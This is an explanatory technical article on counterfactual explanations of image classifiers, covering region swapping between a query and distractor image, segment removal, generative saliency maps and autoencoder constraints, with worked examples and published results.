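# Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers: region replacement, generative saliency maps and autoencoder constraints

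## What a counterfactual explanation is and what access it needs

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier shows how an image would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer. Suppose a program reads a handwritten digit as a 6, but reads it as a 5 when the stroke at the lower left is removed. The change shows that the original answer depended on that stroke. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave this kind of explanation its general form in machine learning, though they were concerned with decisions about people rather than images. In their example, a loan applicant learns that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant can act on that without knowing how the lender's program works. The user of an image explanation is more often an engineer who wants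 to know whether the classifier responds to the object or to something else in the picture.

The idea of a counterfactual explanation comes from philosophy. According to David Lewis, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, recalls that Lewis thought similarity between worlds was the weak spot of his theory. Counterfactual explanations of image classifiers have the same weakness, because someone has to decide what makes one image close to another. Much of the difficulty comes from that decision.

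### From pixels to scores

An image classifier is a function. It takes an image as a list of pixel values (784 numbers for a grey digit of 28 by 28 pixels, 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224) and returns one score for each class. In a neural network the raw scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

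The probabilities are positive and sum to one, and the class with the largest is the prediction.

Probabilities squeeze together near 0 and 1, which is a nuisance when the task is to measure how much a change to the image matters. Log-odds spread them out again:

$$\text{log-odds}(c) = \log p_c - \log(1 - p_c)$$

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while 0.9 gives about 2.2, 0.99 about 4.6 and 0.999 about 6.9. If covering a dog's nose lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.999 to 0.99, the probability hardly changes, but the log-odds drop by about 2.3. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses log-odds for its method, FIDO. Other methods use logits or log-probabilities, so their scores may not be on the same scale.

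### The basic terms

The query image is the image whose classification needs explaining. A counterfactual is a changed version of it that the classifier assigns to another class, like the 6 that lost a stroke. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) treats closeness to the query image as a measure of quality rather than part of the definition, so in principle any image that changes the classification counts. Under this definition, an unrelated photograph of a dog would be a valid but useless counterfactual for a photograph of a cat.

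A contrastive explanation answers "why this class and not that one?" by identifying what is present in the image and what is absent. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the example of a handwritten 3. It is a 3 and not a 5 because its strokes are present and a short horizontal line at the top is absent.

A saliency map scores each pixel or region by its importance to a prediction. For a photograph of a crested auklet, a small seabird, the map might highlight the crown, neck and beak. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) object that the auklet shares many of these regions with the red-faced cormorant, so the map doesn't explain why the classifier chose one bird over the other. *FiRe* (2026), a paper on generating counterfactuals, makes much the same distinction: saliency maps identify the regions associated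 with a prediction, while counterfactuals show what would need to change. The two approaches overlap in FIDO, which produces a saliency map by testing counterfactual images.

The data manifold is the small part of the space of all possible inputs in which realistic images lie. For example, 784 grey values picked at random look like static and practically never form a digit. An autoencoder gives a rough way to tell whether an image lies near the manifold. It is a network that compresses an input to a short latent code and reconstructs the input from that code. After training on digits, it should redraw a clean 4 well and a 4 with stray dots scattered over it badly, because it has only learned to encode strokes. The reconstruction error then serves as a measure of how unrealistic the image is.

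An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Freiesleben shows a 0 with random dots around it that a digit classifier labels as a 5.

### Which change to look for

The question "What would have to change?" is too vague to answer by computation. Published methods make it precise in different ways, so their explanations are not interchangeable.

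One kind of counterfactual explanation identifies the regions of an image that would change the classifier's prediction if they were replaced with regions from an image of another class. This requires a distractor image, which is a real image that the classifier already assigns to the other class. Given photographs of an auklet and a cormorant, the method of Goyal and colleagues marks the beak in both, because the classifier would shift towards cormorant if the auklet's beak looked like the cormorant's. The user picks the other class and the distractor, so the explanation holds for that pair of images and may differ with another distractor.

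Another approach is to ask which regions change the classifier's answer when they are removed. David Martens and Foster Provost had done this for text before Wachter and colleagues wrote, by deleting words from a document until its label changed. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, apply the procedure to images by removing segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels, and call it SEDC. Pixels can't be deleted like words because a pixel always has some value, so a removed region has to be replaced with a fill, which can be grey, blur, or the output of an inpainter, a generative model that produces a fill from the remaining pixels. A mask assigns each pixel 1 where the original stays and 0 where the fill replaces it.

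Another kind of explanation identifies the minimal addition that would change the classifier's answer, called the pertinent negative, and the minimal part of the image that suffices to keep it, called the pertinent positive. Dhurandhar and colleagues took the terms from medicine. A patient with cough, cold and fever but no sputum or chills probably has flu and not pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are the pertinent positives, and the missing sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives. For the 3 above, the pertinent negative is the line at the top that would make it a 5.

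The region that must be removed to change a classifier's answer can differ from the region that is sufficient to keep it. In a photograph with two identical dogs, removing one leaves the answer "dog" in place, so a region whose removal changes the answer has to cover both, but either dog alone is enough to keep the answer. FIDO can run in both modes. Chang and colleagues did most of their experiments in the sufficiency mode, looking for the smallest region that keeps the class when the inpainter redraws everything else. Such a region is close to a pertinent positive, except that its background is generated rather than empty.

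### Why the smallest change can look like noise

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the query image, $x'$ the image the search looks for, $f(x')$ the classifier's output for it, and $y'$ the desired output, for instance a probability near 1 for the alternative class. The class-change term on the left shrinks as the output approaches the target, the distance term $d(x, x')$ grows as the image moves away from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The search holds the classifier's weights fixed and minimises over $x'$ with an ordinary optimiser, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is near enough to $y'$. Because the search can stop in a poor local minimum, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random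 points and keep the best result; the others can serve as alternative explanations. If $\lambda$ stays too small, the search returns an image that the classifier still assigns to the original class, so the flip rate, the share of explanations whose changed image the classifier assigns to another class, is worth reporting.

This objective doesn't require the change to involve meaningful parts of the image, such as beaks or strokes. The squared Euclidean distance, for example, adds up the squares of all pixel changes. If every pixel has the same effect on the score and the score must change by 1, altering one pixel by 1 gives a squared distance of 1. Altering 10,000 pixels by 0.0001 each changes the score just as much but gives a squared distance of only 0.0001. The optimiser will therefore always choose the second solution, which a person sees as a faint haze or doesn't see at all. Wachter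 and colleagues recommend the $L_1$ distance instead, which adds up the absolute changes and tends to concentrate them in a few variables. This works well for a loan application, where the variables are quantities such as income and debts, but in an image they are isolated pixels. Vermeire and Martens note that in extreme cases an adversarial change alters only a single pixel, which nobody could interpret as an explanation.

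Wachter and colleagues observed that the literature on adversarial attacks had already extensively studied the smallest change that alters a classification, and that such a change is "a counterfactual by a different name". They added that it matters at least as much that a counterfactual describes a possible world as that it describes a close one. Their own demonstrations used tabular data, and even there the optimiser returned 0.3 or −0.4 for a race variable that can only be 0 or 1. They thought counterfactuals for natural images needed further research before anyone could rely on them.

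The meaning of the noise is not settled, and Freiesleben reviews competing accounts of why classifiers respond to such changes. Some accounts place adversarial examples in improbable regions of the input space or just outside the real data, where training did not push the classifier to behave sensibly. Another holds that classifiers pick up patterns that do predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. If that last account is right, a noise-like counterfactual may correctly describe what the classifier relies on, even though humans cannot read it. On the other accounts, it describes behaviour that real images rarely trigger.

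The same objective produces both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, so something else must distinguish them. Freiesleben uses two properties. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be, since the 6 without its lower-left stroke may really be a 5. A counterfactual must also be as close to the original as possible, while an adversarial example can be further away.

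The usual fix is to require that the result stay realistic. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, state the standard problem as finding the nearest image on the data manifold that flips the class, with distance measured along the manifold. They explain that this is not enough, because a classifier can have small, unrepresentative fluctuations in its output even among realistic images, and a search for the minimal change will find them. If a portrait is already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", the nearest counterfactual changes a faint mix of unrelated pixels, although a clearly altered mouth would tell the user more. Requiring realism can also be a drawback, because a classifier may rely on the background, and a good explanation then has to expose that flaw even if the resulting picture is ugly.

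The methods in the table at the end of this section guard against noise by narrowing the search. Goyal and colleagues think that optimising pixels directly is unlikely to give interpretable results, so they allow only content from a real distractor image. SEDC removes whole segments. FIDO fills removed regions with an inpainter, and the contrastive explanations method of Dhurandhar and colleagues can add an autoencoder's reconstruction error to its objective.

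### What "model-agnostic" covers

Papers in this field often describe a method as model-agnostic or suitable for a black box, but users cannot determine from either phrase whether the method will run on their classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, separates three levels of access. For an image classifier, query-only access limits the user to submitting images and reading the outputs. With gradient access, the user can also compute how the output changes with each input pixel. This requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network, and excludes random forests. With internal access, the user can also read and alter the network's intermediate features.

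Region swapping needs access to the network's internals. Goyal and colleagues split the network into a front part that turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and a back part that turns the grid into class scores. They then replace cells in the query image's grid with cells from the distractor image's grid. Because they edit the features, the method does not have to produce an edited photograph. The exhaustive version of the search needs many runs of the back part but no gradients. Even so, it cannot be run through an outside service that accepts images and returns labels.

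Chang and colleagues call FIDO model-agnostic and in the same sentence limit it to "any differentiable classifier". It needs gradients at every step.

Going by its published equations, the contrastive explanations method needs gradient access, but descriptions of it are inconsistent. The original paper's abstract refers to a black box classifier, yet the update step contains the gradient of an objective that includes the classifier's scores, and the implementation used TensorFlow's gradient-descent solver. A year later, in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and Balakrishnan (2019) described the original as a method for differentiable models to which one has complete access. They offered a version that only queries class probabilities, but it is for structured data, not images. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*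 (2021) classes the original as specific to neural networks. The table in the 2020 review lists it under gradient access, but the text counts FISTA, the optimisation algorithm the method uses, among the gradient-free ones.

The published SEDC algorithm runs on queries alone, but the queries must return class scores, not just the name of the winning class. It uses the scores to select which segments to remove next, based on how far the score of the predicted class falls.

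A user who can only query a model can still estimate its gradient by making extra queries. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) starts from this fact. The simplest method changes one pixel value at a time and queries the model again, which takes 150,528 extra queries to estimate a single gradient for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Better sampling needs fewer queries, but a method that takes hundreds of gradient steps is still poorly suited to a service that charges per query.

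Newer methods also differ in the access they need. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) searches in the classifier's own feature space and learns a mapping from there back to images, so it needs internal access. Other methods generate the counterfactual with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. Several of these follow the classifier's gradients, but Bender and colleagues name three that do not (TIME, GCD and DiffEx).

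Most users will lack the access that some methods need, so they can rule those out first. The next consideration is who chooses the alternative class. In region swapping, the user chooses it. SEDC uses whichever class the prediction changes to first, though a variant, SEDC-T, takes a target class. The contrastive explanations method uses the nearest other class. FIDO scores only the class under study and doesn't name an alternative.

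| Method | Question | Access needed | Extra material | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region swapping, Goyal and colleagues | Which regions, if taken from an image of another class, change the answer? | Internal | A distractor image | Matching regions marked in the query and distractor images |
| SEDC, Vermeire and Martens | Which small set of segments changes the answer when removed? | Query-only, with class scores | A segmentation of the image and a simple fill such as mean colour or blur | The set of segments, the changed image and its new class |
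| FIDO, Chang and colleagues | Which smallest region lowers the class score when removed, or keeps it high when all else is replaced? | Gradient | An inpainter | A saliency map |
| Contrastive explanations method, Dhurandhar and colleagues | What minimal addition changes the answer, and what minimal part suffices to keep it? | Gradient, as published | A pixel value that counts as "empty"; an autoencoder (optional) | A pertinent negative and a pertinent positive, each as a set of pixels |

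## Replacing regions with those of an image from another class

Region swapping takes a query image $I$ with predicted class $c$ and a distractor image $I'$ with predicted class $c'$, and looks for the fewest regions of $I'$ that change the prediction from $c$ to $c'$ when they replace regions of $I$. The method of Goyal and colleagues still serves as a baseline, for instance in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025).

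### Editing the image inside the network

The pieces are cells of the network's feature grid, not patches of pixels. A convolutional network builds up this grid step by step, and each cell holds a long list of numbers about what it has detected around that place. In VGG-16, the network that Goyal and colleagues explained on photographs of birds, the last such grid has 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers each, and they cut the network there. With $f$ for the front part, or feature extractor, and $g$ for the back part, or decision part, the log-probabilities of the classes are:

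$$\log P(Y \mid I) = g(f(I))$$

Written out as a table, $f(I)$ has one row per cell and one column per feature, so 49 rows and 512 columns for VGG-16. An edit overwrites some rows of the query's table with rows from the distractor's:

$$f(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')$$

The gate $a$ is a list of 49 zeros and ones. A 1 replaces the cell and a 0 keeps it, the reverse of the convention for masks. The symbol $\circ$ multiplies each row by its gate value. $P$ is a permutation matrix, a square table with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. It reorders the distractor's cells so that each can move to any position in the query, but only to one. For example, with four cells, if $a = (0, 1, 0, 0)$ and $P$ moves distractor cell 4 to position 2, the result is query cell 1, distractor cell 4, query cell 3 and query cell 4.

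Goyal and colleagues call the task the minimum-edit counterfactual problem:

$$\min_{P,\,a}\ \|a\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c' = \arg\max_y\, g_y\bigl((1-a)\circ f(I) + a \circ P f(I')\bigr), \quad a_i \in \{0,1\}, \quad P \in \mathcal{P}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all permutation matrices, and $\|a\|_1$ is the number of replaced cells, since $a$ contains only zeros and ones. The problem always has a solution, because replacing every cell with its counterpart turns the query into the distractor. That solution explains nothing, so the objective is to minimize the number of replaced cells.

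Finding the true minimum is hard because the number of candidates grows rapidly with the number of swaps. On a 7 by 7 grid there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways to make one swap, about 2.8 million ways to make two, and about 2 billion ways to make three.

### The greedy search and its cost

The practical method gives up on testing combinations and makes one swap at a time:

1. Run the query and the distractor through $f$ once and keep both grids. Check that the classifier really assigns the distractor to $c'$.
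2. Copy one distractor cell into one query position, run $g$ on the result and note the log-probability of $c'$. Do this for every pair of cells.
3. Keep the swap that gives the highest log-probability.
4. If the class is now $c'$, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2, leaving out the swaps already made.
5. Mark the chosen cells in the two photographs.

The published stopping test in step 4 is that $c'$ scores higher than $c$. With 200 bird species, a third species could outscore both, so an implementation should check that $c'$ scores higher than every other class.

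The search repeats only the back part of the network, $g$, which takes much less computation than the front part. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, put one run of VGG-16's front part at 15.4 billion multiply-add operations and one run of its back part at 0.12 billion. Testing the 2,401 swaps for a single edit therefore takes about 288 billion operations, nearly nineteen times as many as one run of the front part. Testing them all in one batch also requires holding 2,401 copies of the grid in memory, some 60 million numbers. An explanation with seven edits takes almost 15,000 runs of $g$.

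Goyal and colleagues needed between 1.3 and 1.9 seconds per bird image on a Titan Xp, a graphics card from 2017. The computation grows with the square of the number of cells, so a finer grid soon becomes impractical. In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) proposed a faster method that combines heat maps instead of searching, and they timed the exhaustive search for comparison. On a 14 by 14 grid of VGG-16, which allows 38,416 swaps, the search took about 50 seconds per image. On a 7 by 7 grid of ResNet-50, another common convolutional network, it took about 0.9 seconds.

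### A worked example

In a simple example with two classes and a grid of four cells, the new class's score minus the old class's score is the sum of the cells' contributions. The four query cells contribute −4, −3, −1 and 0, so the old class scores 8 points higher. The four distractor cells would contribute 3, 2, 1 and −1, regardless of where they are placed.

A swap changes the total by the distractor cell's contribution minus the query cell's. The search tries all sixteen:

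| Query cell replaced | by the 3 | by the 2 | by the 1 | by the −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | +7 | +6 | +5 | +3 |
| −3 | +6 | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| −1 | +4 | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| 0 | +3 | +2 | +1 | −1 |

The best swap puts the 3 in place of the −4 and raises the total from −8 to −1. The classifier still predicts the old class, so the search repeats with the three cells left on each side. The best swap now puts the 2 in place of the −3 and raises the total to +4, which flips the class after two edits. No single swap could have flipped it, because the largest gain in the table is 7 and the total started at −8.

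Greedy search is optimal in this setting. After $k$ swaps, the total has risen by the sum of the $k$ distractor cells used minus the sum of the $k$ query cells removed. This increase is largest with the $k$ highest distractor cells and the $k$ lowest query cells, which greedy search picks for every $k$. So if any set of $k$ swaps flips the class, the greedy set does too.

Some real networks come close to this. If the back part only averages the cells and applies one linear layer, as the last stage of ResNet-50 does, the difference between two raw class scores is exactly such a sum. In a two-class problem, the exhaustive search is then unnecessary because sorting the contributions of the 49 query cells and the 49 distractor cells gives the same answer.

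The back part of VGG-16, by contrast, has fully connected layers that give each position its own weights, so the same distractor cell can contribute more in one position than in another. That alone can make greedy search miss the best arrangement, even when the contributions still add up. Suppose distractor cell X adds 5 in position 1 and 4 in position 2, while cell Y adds 4 in position 1 and nothing in position 2. Greedy search puts X in position 1, which leaves Y in position 2, for a total of 5. Swapping the two cells would give 8.

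### When two cells matter only together

Interactions between cells are a more serious problem. Suppose the total starts at −5, and the classifier recognises the new species by a black cap together with a white eye ring. Swap A brings in the cap and swap B the eye ring, and they add 6 together but nothing alone. Swaps C, D and E bring in other plumage and add 2 each, whatever else is in the image. All other swaps add nothing.

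The minimum is two edits, A and B, which together take the total to +1. Greedy search never finds them because each shows a gain of 0 on its own. It takes C first and reaches −3, then D for −1, and then E for +1. The result is a valid counterfactual, but it has three edits instead of two, and it shows the user plumage instead of the cap and the eye ring, which would have been the better explanation. Dropping edits afterwards doesn't help, because the flip depends on all three.

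The search output doesn't reveal this, but a user can test for interactions among the chosen cells by comparing the gain from all the edits at once with the sum of the gains from each edit alone. If the two differ a lot, the back part isn't simply adding the edits' effects, and there may well be a smaller set of edits elsewhere. Looking for it means testing pairs of edits, which takes 2.8 million runs of $g$ on the full grid. If the bird covers only 15 cells in each photograph, testing pairs within the bird takes 22,050 runs, about nine times as many as one ordinary step.

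Zhang and colleagues restrict the candidates in a similar way, but to speed up the one-cell search rather than to test pairs. They outline the object with a segmentation model, drop all cells outside it, and first try the query cells that a saliency map ranks highest. Adding these steps to the original search on ResNet-50 lowered the average number of edits on birds from 3.5 to 3.0. However, a search confined to the bird can't reveal that the classifier relied on the water behind it, a drawback they don't discuss at length.

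Vandenhende and colleagues also acknowledge that searching one cell at a time is a limitation of their own work, and leave a search over several regions at once to future work. Another way around this limitation is to score each cell by its Shapley value, which averages the cell's effect over all the combinations of other cells it could join. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025), a paper on explaining misclassified images, uses an approximation of this value. In the example above, the exact Shapley values are 3 for A and B and 2 for C, D and E, so the cap and the eye ring would rank highest, though an approximation from few samples may miss them.

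### Replacing the search with an optimisation

Goyal and colleagues also offer a version that uses gradients instead of testing every swap. In this version, the gate $a$ and each row of $P$ can take fractional values that sum to one. They enforce this by defining $a$ as the softmax of a list $\alpha$, and each row of $P$ as the softmax of the matching row of a table $M$. Gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.3, then adjusts the entries of $\alpha$ and $M$ (49 and 2,401 of them on a 7 by 7 grid) to raise the log-probability of $c'$.

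Without further constraints, the optimisation can settle on a blend, such as a tenth of one distractor cell mixed into ten query cells, which doesn't single out any region. Two extra loss terms discourage this by penalising the entropy of $a$ and of the rows of $P$. Entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \log a_i$, is zero when all the weight is on one cell and reaches its maximum, about 3.9 for 49 cells, when the weight is spread evenly. If the final weights are still spread out, the entropy terms were too weak. In any case, it is safer to round to the largest entries and run $g$ again on the resulting hard swap, because the score of a blend is a poor guide to the score of a real replacement.

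On the birds, the relaxation found the same solution as the exhaustive search in 79.98% of cases, and its probability for the new class was on average 92% of the exhaustive search's. Both versions are greedy, so the 79.98% measures agreement with the best single swap at each step, not how often either version finds the true minimum.

### How many edits it takes

The original experiments, from 2019, used small networks for characters and VGG-16 for birds. The characters come from Omniglot's Sanskrit alphabet, and the bird photographs come from CUB, a standard collection of 200 species.

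| Images | Classifier accuracy | Grid | Alternative class | Average edits to flip | Share of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.4% | 4 × 4 | Random | 2.67 | 17% |
| Omniglot characters | 66.8% | 4 × 4 | Random | 1.46 | 9% |
| CUB birds | 79.4% | 7 × 7 | Random | 7.4 | 15% |
| CUB birds | 79.4% | 7 × 7 | Similar species | 5.3 | 11% |

Edit counts are hard to interpret without the size of the grid. Birds need far more edits than digits, but the edits cover a similar share of the grid. Similar species take fewer edits than random ones, as one would hope. The low figure for Omniglot may partly reflect a weak classifier, whose predictions are presumably easier to change.

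The bird result has held up. Vandenhende and colleagues ran the method again in 2022 and got 5.4 edits with VGG-16 for similar species, and 3.6 with ResNet-50 when the alternative was the species the classifier most often confused with the right one. Zhang and colleagues list 3.5 edits for ResNet-50 on birds, and on dog breeds 4.3 for ResNet-50 and 6.3 for VGG-16. But their baseline figures match the 2022 ones almost exactly, so they are probably not new measurements. Both papers use only these two networks, from the mid-2010s, and there seems to be no comparable test on a vision transformer.

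The average number of edits can also hide failed searches, so the flip rate should be reported with it. Chowdhury and colleagues say in one passage that searches of this kind occasionally fail to find a counterfactual, and in another that they frequently fail. In principle, the greedy search can use every distractor cell and still not reach $c'$, because it may have put them in the wrong places.

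Measuring whether the method picks the right regions is harder, because nobody knows in advance what a classifier relies on. Goyal and colleagues therefore built a case where the answer is clear, using tiny images with nine compartments, one of which holds a circle, a square or a triangle. The method marked the right compartments every time. This is a useful first test for any new implementation, but an easy one, because a single compartment decides the class. On the bird photographs, the marked regions lay on the bird 97% of the time (94.2% in the 2022 rerun), but they showed the same body part in both photographs only 20% of the time. Later work addresses this weakness by matching parts.

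The method can also help to explain a mistake. In one case, the classifier misclassified a red-winged blackbird as a bronzed cowbird. When the correct species was the alternative class, the search copied a red wing spot from the distractor image. That spot was hardly visible in the query photograph, which probably explains the error.

### Do the explanations teach people anything?

Goyal and colleagues tested the explanations on 26 machine learning graduate students. In each session, a student used nine training images to learn to tell two bird species apart, then classified five test images without help. After a wrong answer in training, one version of the interface showed the counterfactual regions, a second showed a saliency map from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, and a third showed only that the answer was wrong.

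Students who saw counterfactual regions got 78.77% of the test images right, compared with 74.29% for those who saw Grad-CAM and 71.09% for those who saw no explanation. These differences are too uncertain to rely on, because the confidence level was 87% for the advantage over no explanation and only 51% for the advantage over Grad-CAM, both below the customary 95%. Goyal and colleagues call for further study of the comparison with saliency maps. In a smaller test, nine people who knew no machine learning also did better with counterfactual regions (72.4%) than with no explanation (61.7%).

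Wang and Vasconcelos criticised this design because the students saw the whole photograph with a box on it, so they could have learned from anything outside the box, and because the species also differed in colour. In their own test, they darkened everything except the highlighted regions and chose two species that can't be told apart by colour alone. In the two control groups, learners who saw randomly placed regions scored 60% and learners who saw the whole image scored 77%, while those who saw SCOUT's regions scored 95%. Well-chosen regions can therefore teach better than the full photograph, at least for that pair of species, but the test did not include region swapping.

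Vandenhende and colleagues included the original method in a larger study with 155 pairs of species and 25 paid online workers. They blurred everything outside the highlighted regions. Workers who learned from the original method's regions scored 76.7%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the regions do carry usable information. The study had no random-region or whole-image control, so it doesn't show whether the regions teach better than an ordinary photograph. There seems to be no later teaching study of the original method. A region that helps a person learn a species need not be one the classifier depends on, so even a clear result would be stronger evidence that the explanations are useful than that they are accurate.

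### The composite picture never went through the classifier

Papers on region swapping often show a third image beside the query and the distractor, in which a patch of the distractor sits on the query. The search never tested this image, although it looks like the counterfactual. Goyal and colleagues make it afterwards by aligning the centres of the two regions and pasting one over the other, and they say that it is a visualisation. The classifier's prediction flipped when the edited feature grid was passed through only the later layers of the classifier.

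The two can differ for several reasons. A pasted patch has hard edges, which the front part may respond to. It also changes the features of neighbouring cells, whereas the search changed only one cell. The copied cell also contains information about its surroundings in the distractor, which the patch lacks. Goyal and colleagues call the method faithful by design because it works directly on the classifier being explained. That is fair for the back part, but the edited grid may give it a combination of features that no real image would produce. The search has less room to exploit this than a pixel optimiser, since it can only choose among real cells, but nothing in the objective prevents it.

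The clearest sign of a problem is a composite that the full classifier still assigns to the old class. Some composites also look absurd. In one published example, the method replaces a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In another, it correctly selects the neck as the part to recolour, but the birds' poses don't match and the picture looks broken.

Checking a composite means running it once through the whole classifier and reporting the predicted class. Over a set of images, this gives two flip rates, one for edited features and one for composites. If the rate for composites is low, it is better to show the two photographs with their marked regions and leave the composite out. The caption should also give the number of edits. Many published figures show only the first swap, but bird images need more than five on average to change class, so most of these figures show an image that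 has moved towards the other class without reaching it.

Other methods try to close the gap. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that swapping features between two real images can cause more artefacts, and pairs each image with a generated counterpart instead. Chowdhury and colleagues train a generator to turn edited features back into an image, with a penalty whenever the classifier classifies the image differently from the features. This penalty isn't sufficient by itself. When they also required the image to stay close to the original, the generator began to add invisible noise that changed the class, so they had to replace that requirement with a different one.

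### A cell sees more than its box

On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32. It is natural to draw that square and read it as the region that mattered. The cell's receptive field, meaning all the pixels that can affect its value, is much larger. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the formula for its width:

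$$r_0 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Bigl( (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i \Bigr) + 1$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its filter moves at each step. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutions of width 3 and five pooling layers of width 2 and stride 2. The convolutions add 180 pixels and the pooling layers add 31, and the final 1 in the formula brings the width of the field to 212 pixels. The field has about 44 times the area of the 32-pixel square, and for a cell in the middle it covers nearly the whole photograph. For ResNet-50, Vandenhende and colleagues give a width of 299 pixels, which is more than the width of the image.

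Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a pixel's influence on the cell is strongest at the centre of the receptive field and falls off roughly like a bell curve, because central pixels reach the cell by many more paths through the network. So the small box is in about the right place, but the region of influence has no sharp edge. Their proof relies on simplified networks, and this region grows during training, so its size has to be measured.

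The typical warning sign is a box on empty background, which Wang and Vasconcelos found the method sometimes highlights. The classifier may really be using the background, or the cell may be responding to a wing just outside the box. One way to check is to set the gradient to 1 at the chosen cell and to 0 at all others, then propagate it back to the pixels, as Luo and colleagues do. The result shows which pixels the cell responds to. A cell that outputs zero may pass back no gradient, so it helps to average the results over several images.

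If the region of influence is too wide to be informative, the network can be cut earlier. In VGG-16, cutting before the last pooling layer shrinks the region only from 212 to 196 pixels, while the number of swaps grows sixteenfold. Cutting one pooling layer further back requires the same number of swaps but shrinks the region to 100 pixels. In ResNet-50, several late layers share the 7 by 7 grid, so the cut can be moved earlier without adding swaps. Vandenhende and colleagues moved it to the earliest of these layers, and the average number of edits on birds fell from 8.0 to 3.2 with their version of the method.

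### The choice of distractor

Goyal and colleagues tested how much the explanation depends on the distractor image by comparing which query cell the first edit replaced. The edit replaced the same cell 78% of the time when the distractors were different images of the same species, and 42% of the time when they were from different species. Agreement should be lower across species if the explanation is contrastive, because the features that distinguish an auklet from a cormorant may not distinguish it from a gull.

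Later papers interpret the 78% figure differently. Wang and Vasconcelos conclude that a random image of the other class is good enough. Vandenhende and colleagues consider the result sensitive to the distractor, because pose, scale and hidden body parts limit what the search can copy. The figure can support both views because it measures only where the first edit falls in the query. It doesn't measure which part of the distractor the search copies or how many edits follow, both of which a turned head or a hidden wing would affect. Even the first edit falls in a different cell in about one comparison in five.

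It therefore makes sense to repeat the search with perhaps five distractors of the same class. A query cell that the search selects each time is a reasonable basis for an explanation. If the selected cell keeps changing, the explanation is specific to the pair of images and is little evidence about the two classes. A distractor in a similar pose also helps. For the teaching study, Goyal and colleagues chose the image whose body parts lay closest to those in the query. Most collections lack the body-part annotations this requires, so someone may have to pick the distractor by eye.

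## Matching object parts and using several distractor images

The greedy search of Goyal and colleagues ranks swaps only by how much they raise the score of the new class, so it may replace the query bird's wing with a head. Such a swap is of little use to a user as an explanation. Vandenhende and colleagues changed the search to favor swaps between cells that seem to show the same body part, and to allow cells from several distractor images of the new class instead of one.

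### Scoring whether two cells show the same part

Most image collections have no labels for body parts, so the part information has to come from a second, auxiliary network. Vandenhende and colleagues use a ResNet-50 that is self-supervised, meaning that it learned from photographs without labels. Both photographs go through it once, and each cell of the 7 by 7 grid gets a feature vector $u$. The part score for query cell $i$ and distractor cell $j$ is a softmax over dot products:

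$$\mathcal{L}_s(i,j) = \frac{\exp\bigl(u(I)_i \cdot u(I')_j / \tau\bigr)}{\sum_{j'} \exp\bigl(u(I)_i \cdot u(I')_{j'} / \tau\bigr)}$$

The dot product is large when the two vectors are alike, and the softmax turns the 49 dot products for a query cell into probabilities. The temperature $\tau$, here 0.1, controls how strongly the best match dominates. Suppose there are only three distractor cells, with dot products of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. At a temperature of 1, their part scores are close: 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23. At 0.1, they are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002.

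Each step of the search then picks the swap with the highest value of

$$\log P(c' \mid I^*) + \lambda \log \mathcal{L}_s(i,j), \qquad \lambda = 0.4$$

With a weight of 0.4, the search chooses a swap whose part score is a hundred times lower only if its class probability is more than about 6.3 times higher. For example, replacing the wing with a head might raise the probability of the new class to 0.30 with a part score of 0.01, while replacing it with another wing raises the probability to only 0.10 but has a part score of 0.5. The totals are −3.05 for the head and −2.58 for the wing, so the search chooses the wing. Vandenhende and colleagues chose the weight by trying a range of values. Above 0.4, the parts matched hardly any better, and a larger weight requires more edits.

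A stricter rule, which sorts the cells into clusters (for instance, 50) and allows swaps only within a cluster, works worse. With one distractor, it took 9.3 edits on average instead of 6.8, and the two swapped cells showed the same part less often (13.3% against 22.0%).

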